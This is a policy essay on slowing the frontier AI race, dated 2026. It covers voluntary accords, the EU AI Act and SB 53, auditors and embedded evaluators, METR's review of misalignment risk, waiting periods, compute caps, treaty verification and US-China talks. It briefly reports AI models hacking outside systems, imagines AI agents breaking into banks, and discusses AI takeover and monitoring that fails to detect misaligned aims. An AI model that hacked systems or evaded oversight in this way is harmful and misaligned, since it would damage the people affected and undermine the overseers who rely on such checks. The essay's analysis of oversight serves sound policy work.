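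Each layer could catch a failure in the one before it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor or independent board with the power to act might have solved that problem, but better monitoring would not have if the same executives had received the results.

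The Accord gives nobody that power. It has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says its terms amount to telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

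The Accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, and Congress could make its promises legally binding. Until then, a signatory that ignored an auditor would risk only embarrassment. In the earlier table of two developers, a 3-point fine made full testing the better choice for both. The Accord provides some of the inspection needed to enforce such a fine, but it doesn't impose one.

### The two laws already in force

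Providers that break the European Union's AI Act of 2024 can be fined. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Providers of the most powerful models, which are presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce them, including by restricting a model or ordering its withdrawal.

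California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

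| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duty | Largest penalty | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of powerful models in the EU | Test models, reduce risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation | None |
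| Federal testing framework | Companies that volunteer | Submit models for up to 30 days of tests | None | None |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Four layers of control and audit | None | None |

The maximum penalties in the two laws are very different. The largest European fine is 3 percent of annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. By the earlier estimate, four weeks of delay could cost the company $260 million in sales, so skipping the delay would be unprofitable if the chance of having to pay the European fine were above about 13 percent. The largest Californian fine for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in in under eight minutes.

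SB 53 also leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. A company can change a promise it finds inconvenient, as Anthropic did in February, if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law still makes it harder to break a promise quietly, and it protects employees who report serious dangers.

Neither law deals with speed, and they differ on models that a company keeps to itself. The EU Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service, so a model that its developer used only to build a successor could probably be exempt from most of the Act's duties. SB 53 does cover internal use, but its duty is modest. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from that use.

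### Congress after the elections

US federal laws on frontier models were still only proposals at the start of December. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two from June: a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act and OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

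Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, partly to influence that legislation. He wants a law to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. It would also limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI, and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk, including unreleased ones.

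He opposes letting a federal law replace stronger state ones, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. A federal law that overrode SB 53 and required only the commitments already in the Accord would leave American developers with fewer binding duties than they have now.

### How an outsider could check a promise

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. The evaluators would monitor training as well as finished models, check that the company follows its own safety rules, and report incidents. Since September, Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

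Auditors could check a developer's promise to wait before using a new model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer file a hash of each model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. It does not reveal the weights, but any change to them produces a different fingerprint. For a fixed number of days after the filing, the company could use that version only for safety tests. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. An auditor could then compare the fingerprint of any model in use with the dated list of filings.

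This would expose a company that started using a listed model too early. To find a model that the company had never listed, the auditor would also need to know what the company's computers were doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes regular reports on how each company divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research, with an independent auditor to check them. An embedded evaluator who can read internal records and talk to engineers would be more likely to notice a hidden project than one who sees only a finished model.

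Evaluators whom an AI company admits voluntarily have less authority than bank supervisors, because the company can later dismiss them, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Rivals also need to learn the results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a slower pace only if each soon discovers when the other has started to race, so an evaluator who reported only to the company's own board would not help. Evaluators could solve much of this problem by publishing whether a company had kept its promises while keeping the company's methods secret.

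### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026, the outside auditor METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm because of misalignment, meaning aims that their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was true, but it thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

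An audit that finds a model safe because it is weak has to be repeated for each stronger model. METR later estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown by about 85 percent between the middle of July and 20 October, when METR published the review.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring result is then only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high, and that an auditor would report a low risk 90 percent of the time if it were low and 60 percent of the time if it were high. After a report of low risk, the chance that the risk is high would still be about 14 percent.

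Access let METR learn something that outsiders could not have found in the public version of Anthropic's report. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from that version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also deserves credit for publishing an unwelcome judgment of a company it depends on for access.

Auditors who check a slowdown have an easier job than METR had. They can use a company's records to check whether it waited 14 days, but nobody can yet reliably determine whether a model has dangerous aims. Embedded evaluators could therefore make a promise to slow down credible well before they could certify that a model is safe.

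### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, to work on security and alignment first. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

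One reader of StanislavKrym's post about the delay asked whether Anthropic was just calling the normal gap between two training runs a delay. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by checking the original schedule, which outsiders have not seen.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to improve the capabilities of later models. It can use the new model for safety research immediately. Amodei suggests that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend it.

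*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop. He supposes that reaching a critical level of capability might take six more generations of Claude, in which case six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days.

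### How six weeks becomes two or three days

Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's computer simulation of AI progress, in which computing power grows at a fixed rate while AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. The forecasters compare when a given capability arrives with and without the delay. Because many inputs are uncertain, they try a wide range of values and report the median result.

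Two to three days is 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The figure is low because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods until January and then use the improved methods in the postponed run.

The simulation's forecasts are very sensitive to its inputs. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI systems are much slower to learn whether a promising experiment will be useful in the real world. That change alone moved the forecast arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. The estimated effect of a delay may be more stable than the date itself, since the same assumptions apply with and without the delay, but nobody has tested that estimate against a real delay.

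The same simulation gives longer delays for a waiting period, as long as companies keep to it throughout the coming acceleration. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the AI Futures Project's model. The other two columns come from Lifland.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
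|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. As a rough calculation, if a model's usefulness for research doubles every 3.6 months, a 14-day wait leaves researchers with a model about 92 percent as useful as the newest one, and a 60-day wait leaves them with one about 68 percent as useful. If usefulness doubled every month, those figures would fall to 73 and 25 percent. A waiting period therefore has little effect at today's pace but would have a much larger one if research sped up. This fits Amodei's description of it as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

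In his figures, Lifland assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company decides which ones do. If it improved a model in many small steps and treated none of them as an advance, the wait might never begin.

A limit on research computing would have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting companies to 15 percent of their computing power for capability research from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI improving AI by about a year. They expect that even this would not prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to prepare something stronger. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo would ideally combine a computing limit with a waiting period, because the limit slows research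 immediately and the waiting period does more later.

### Did anything slow down?

METR's November 2026 report on AI research capabilities shows no sign of a slowdown. It measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025, and now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

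In November, OpenAI published its record of how well its base models predict unseen computer code. METR calculated from this record that the models' errors had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

Companies also kept releasing new models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 58 days after Amodei's first essay. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6, which officials had held back in the summer, to GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

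This evidence rules out a dramatic halt but not a moderate slowdown. Most of METR's trend comes from models that companies built before September. If the best model on 12 September could do 20-hour tasks, the best model on 20 November could do tasks of about 31 hours at METR's pace, or about 25 hours at half that pace. With so few models and so few long tasks, a difference of that size is hard to tell from chance, and METR says capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The postponed training run would also not have produced a finished model by 20 November.

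The trend also has no comparison group. Hill and Stein could estimate the effect of competition on protein research because some publicly funded groups had much less to gain from being first. The AI industry has no similar group of frontier developers. All the American frontier developers experienced the Hugging Face breach, the government's orders and the Accord within a few months. If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI does not, the difference between them won't show the effect of Anthropic's restraint, because OpenAI may have changed its speed in response. A company may also hold back its releases while its research accelerates.

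Audited figures for computing power would be better evidence. If a company moved half of its research computing to serving customers, outsiders could see that sacrifice months before its next model came out. The figures would not prove why the company did it, since it might have wanted to earn more money.

### Who gains from slowing down

Amodei's first essay appeared about two weeks before the press obtained Anthropic's plans for a share sale. Basu says the plans set out a path to a valuation of over $2 trillion. A company that asks for regulation just before selling shares may hope to look responsible, or to shape the rules that will apply to it. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning is unlikely to attract investors, though companies have legal reasons to disclose risks.

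The second essay came after the shares began trading, so it could not have been meant to help the original sale. The share price rose anyway. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His motives are hard to judge from outside, but they matter less if evaluators can check what the company does.

Other critics object that Anthropic is among the fastest in the race. On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while trying to build it first. The organisers also point out that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed the statement, and the organisers counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

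Amodei replies that a leading company can start a "race to the top". When new employees chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate. He adds that Anthropic does not need to lead, since Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place.

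The models discussed earlier give both sides some support. In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone achieves only 27 percent of what a common rule would. Anthropic is therefore right that it cannot solve the problem by itself, but slowing down alone would still help appreciably. The Center for AI Safety's statement is a reasonable response to a company that asks others to trust its voluntary promises nine months after withdrawing one.

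Smaller companies complain instead that rules written with the leaders' help will protect the leaders. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act try to avoid this by applying their provisions only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that the exemptions spare them in practice. Limits on speed affect the leader differently depending on which companies they bind. If every company had to keep to the same rate, the leader would stay in front. A rule like Anthropic's waiting period, which applies only to models that advance the frontier, would slow the leader most, because a follower could use its newest model immediately and catch up.

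American antitrust law forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a private agreement among AI companies to develop new products more slowly could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Each company may still slow down on its own, and companies can share safety research with less legal risk than release schedules. If Congress limited the pace of development, companies could slow down together without a private agreement.

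Lifland welcomes most of the rules Amodei proposes but doubts that an American law would be enough. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would need an agreement with China.

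## Agreements and deterrence between states

The agreement with China that Lifland thinks necessary would have to hold between two governments that distrust each other and are not subject to a common court. Rival states have made such agreements hold for battleships and nuclear missiles, but not for biological weapons. The outcomes depended largely on how much each side could see of the other's forces and how much it could gain by cheating.

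### Battleships, missiles and germs

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped the total weight of five powers' battleships at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took about three years to build in a yard that foreign naval attachés could watch, so no navy could add one in secret. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the permitted 10,000 tons by more than a tenth, but the extra weight made them only slightly better ships and didn't change the balance of power.

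The navies then competed in whatever the treaty had left uncapped. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so they began building cruisers up to the size limit. Britain, the United States and Japan had to sign a second treaty in 1930 to cap cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan resented being held to 60 percent of the British and American battleship totals. The first treaty let members leave on two years' notice, so Japan could escape the limits without cheating. It gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, after nearly 15 years.

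The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to nuclear limits that they could check from a distance. Their 1963 treaty with Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where tests leave traces that spread far beyond a country's borders. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. The Soviet Union offered at most three such visits a year and the United States wanted at least seven, so the treaty did not cover underground tests. The two countries then carried out more than a thousand underground tests.

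The first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, applied to launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and both sides fitted more warheads to each one. But satellites were good at finding large objects, and in 1983 American analysts used them to spot a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where a companion treaty on missile defences did not allow it. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989.

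Inspections began only with the 1987 treaty, which eliminated 2,692 shorter-range missiles. For 13 years, each country kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. Neither side would have gained much by cheating, since both still had thousands of other warheads. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of fielding a banned missile. By the time the last treaty limiting long-range weapons expired in February 2026, the two countries had kept some limits on their weapons, with gaps, for more than half a century.

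The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and production of germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, much of it disguised as civilian drug research. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, so satellite photographs proved little. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A defector revealed the scale of the programme in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

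The Soviet Union never gave up its germ weapons. The United States continued to abstain, mainly because it had already renounced its own in 1969, judging them of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. By cheating, the Soviet Union gained a weapon its rival had given up, with little risk of being caught. In 2001 the American government rejected a draft inspection scheme, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies could raise the same two objections to inspections.

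### What outsiders can see of AI

A large training run leaves physical traces. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw 45 megawatts. A site like that needs its own substation and rows of cooling units, which a satellite can photograph.

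But the same result takes less computing every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. After two years at that rate, an equally capable model would need 4,000 chips and less than 6 megawatts, about as much power as a medium-sized factory uses. METR's analysis of OpenAI's records suggests that progress has been much faster in 2026. Katzke and Futerman are probably right that nobody could hide a frontier project today. By 2028, it would be far easier to hide a project that matched today's frontier, so any cap on the size of training runs would have to fall over time.

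| | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output and declared sales, since few companies make advanced chips | Where smuggled or resold chips end up |
| Data centres | Buildings, cooling and power lines | What the chips inside are computing |
| Training runs | Perhaps heavy power use for weeks | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Research | Hiring and published papers | New methods, and experiments that AI systems run themselves |
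| Finished models | Whatever the developer releases | Copies of the weights, which fit on a few disks |

The second row resembles the problem with missiles, because a satellite can locate the container but cannot show what is inside. This matters more for AI than it did for missiles. Larsen and Dean want companies to limit the share of their computing power that goes to capability research, but a data center looks the same in a satellite image whatever that share is. The research row looks more like the germ weapons case. If governments capped only large training runs, developers could put their effort into better methods and many small experiments, much as navies turned to cruisers when treaties capped battleships.

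### What verification would require

The proposals of the past few years all try to establish some form of inspection inside data centres. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an influential design in which chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the records and ask the owner to show how each model was trained. They could then repeat small parts of the training to check the owner's account.

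Inspectors could look for forbidden training runs by checking a random sample of a country's declared chips instead of every chip. If one percent of those chips held records of a forbidden run, a random check of 300 would find at least one of them 95 percent of the time. The check would miss undeclared chips, so inspectors would also need a reliable count of chips from the factory onwards. That would be easier for new chips than for the millions already sold, some of them through smugglers.

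*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification, so that an agreement would not depend on any one of them. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. Several of the technical options still need years of research and testing. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would take an enormous risk, and an American one might go to prison.

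The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter treaty (Scher et al., 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the banned level, so anyone trying to evade the ban faster would have to connect many unregistered clusters. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because they would quickly undermine the cap. Inspectors would find this restriction the hardest to check.

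The 2026 proposals for companies could be extended to states. An auditor could compare dated fingerprints of models with the models in use, or check reports of how a company divides its computing power. Between states, the auditor would work for a rival or a body the rival helps run, inside buildings that may also be used for military work. Inspectors at the Soviet missile plant could measure what left the plant without learning how to build it. AI inspectors would need something similar, such as a sealed device that reports only whether a rule was broken, and each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with it.

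Time may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Fifteen years passed between the first limits on missile launchers and the first inspectors at a factory gate, while the takeoff in Gan's model lasts 18 months at full speed. Governments would therefore have to build much of the inspection system before they agreed on what to limit, as the employees implied in their July 2026 statement when they asked for tools first.

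Inspection can be imperfect as long as it exposes cheating before the cheater benefits. How quickly it must do so depends on how lasting an advantage the winner of the race would gain, which has long been disputed. A secret project that inspectors discover after six months has gained little if rivals can copy its advances within months. But if a six-month lead could bring permanent dominance, hardly any achievable inspection would be good enough.

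### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain each other without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the rival was close to using AI to dominate the world. The expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that something like it already exists because data centres are so easy to damage.

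A state that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project might first spy on it, then quietly corrupt its training runs, then launch a cyberattack on its power supply, and bomb the data centre only as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to tell each other about these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, and would use inspections to reduce the chance of an attack based on a mistake.

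A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project works only if the state making it can detect a dangerous project in time and disable it, and the rival believes it would. The rival must also expect to be left alone if it holds back, or it gains nothing by doing so. Suppose a government gains 100 points if its project succeeds and loses 50 if the project is sabotaged. If it cares only about those points, it will go ahead unless the chance of sabotage is above two thirds, so a moderate chance of detection is not enough to deter it when the prize is large.

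Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states cannot reliably watch each other's progress. A state could miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. Suppose one large project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency flags 90 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the other projects. If a government attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless ones.

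Deterrence also lacks an obvious red line. Seismologists can tell when a nuclear test happened, but an AI system that does research improves gradually, on the same chips that served customers the week before. If a government draws the line early, it must threaten war over an improvement as small as a better programming assistant, but if it draws the line late, the project may be finished before anyone acts.

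In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warn that attacks on AI projects could escalate. Past attacks on nuclear programmes offer limited reassurance. Around 2009 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Iran replaced within about a year. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger programme in secret. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China and the United States both do.

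An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further, arguing that if being first to AGI brings an overwhelming advantage, deterrence gives way to the rush to deploy that Tan describes. This is a strong objection to the essay's main target, seeking safety by building more chips and bigger models. It is a weaker objection to sabotage, which is meant to stop anyone from gaining that advantage. But a country that expects sabotage will want to scatter its computers, bury them and finish quickly, and each of those steps would also make an agreement harder to verify.

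Threats of sabotage therefore seem more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one. An agreement could at least define violations and let an accused state show that it had not committed one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In a first step, President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' accounts. Officials from the two countries had held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva that May. The nuclear understanding required little of either government, since neither had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no way to verify compliance. But it showed that the two governments could agree to publicly rule out one use of AI.

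Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 produced two more arrangements. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses almost identical wording but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

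Neither passage limits what anyone may build or how fast. The summit closed without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on crisis communications, noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The Chinese ministry also said that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

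People have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A 1971 American-Soviet agreement was more specific, requiring each side to notify the other immediately of an accident that could lead to a nuclear explosion and to give notice of certain missile launches. Before the summit, economic officials discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, so a similar list of events to report may follow.

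A channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If he had declined a call while AI agents were breaking into Chinese banks, Beijing would have had to guess whether the American government had sent them. The new channel could prevent a wrong guess, which is valuable even though it would not slow AI development.

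The dialogue might eventually help the two governments agree to limit dangerous models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common tests would give them a shared way to describe a dangerous model, which they would need before agreeing to any limits. According to the same report, when Trump agreed to the channel in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

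### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His words, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the scope unclear, because he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions. The broader version could cover a drone choosing a target, while the narrower one might cover only the order to start an attack.

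The official Chinese account is vaguer still. In the report by the state news agency, Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI "under human control", but the report does not mention a military agreement. Xi may have made one in private, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a commitment. Over a week later, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons is firmer evidence of a shared position because it appears in both governments' accounts.

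EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules that Monday. Bessent saw no contradiction and said competition had nothing to do with requiring a human in major operations. He is right that rivals can ban one dangerous practice while competing over everything else, as the nuclear powers did when they stopped testing in the atmosphere. Such a ban is therefore not evidence that either side is ready to slow down.

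### Why Beijing objected to the slowdown

According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), Amodei's September plan for pacing also urged the American government to deny China advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, which has the same title as the employees' statement, reports that Beijing also called the proposals part of a "Cold War playbook".

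The criticism was convenient for a government whose companies are trying to catch up, but it also had some basis. The Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) describes the ministry as objecting to the call to curb China's capabilities, which differs from objecting to a slower pace. Under the plan, American companies would slow down while Washington held China back, and talks with Beijing would come last. Japan at least took part in the conference that gave it 60 percent of the American battleship total, and it still left the treaty when it could not get equality. China would have even less reason to accept permanent second place in a technology that both governments consider decisive.

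Guo's published remarks did not rule out limits that applied to both countries. After the state visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two presidents had agreed to make good use of the AI talks and prevent misuse, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). But these statements do not commit China to slowing down, and a government that is behind loses nothing by praising cooperation.

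In September, Trump rejected a slowdown because the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to "keep it that way". Amodei's supporters want to use the lead to gain time for safety, but a president who treats the lead as the goal will not give it up for that purpose. An agreement acceptable to both governments would probably have to offer China something in return for stopping short of the frontier, such as access to chips under inspection. November's chip rules moved in the opposite direction. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
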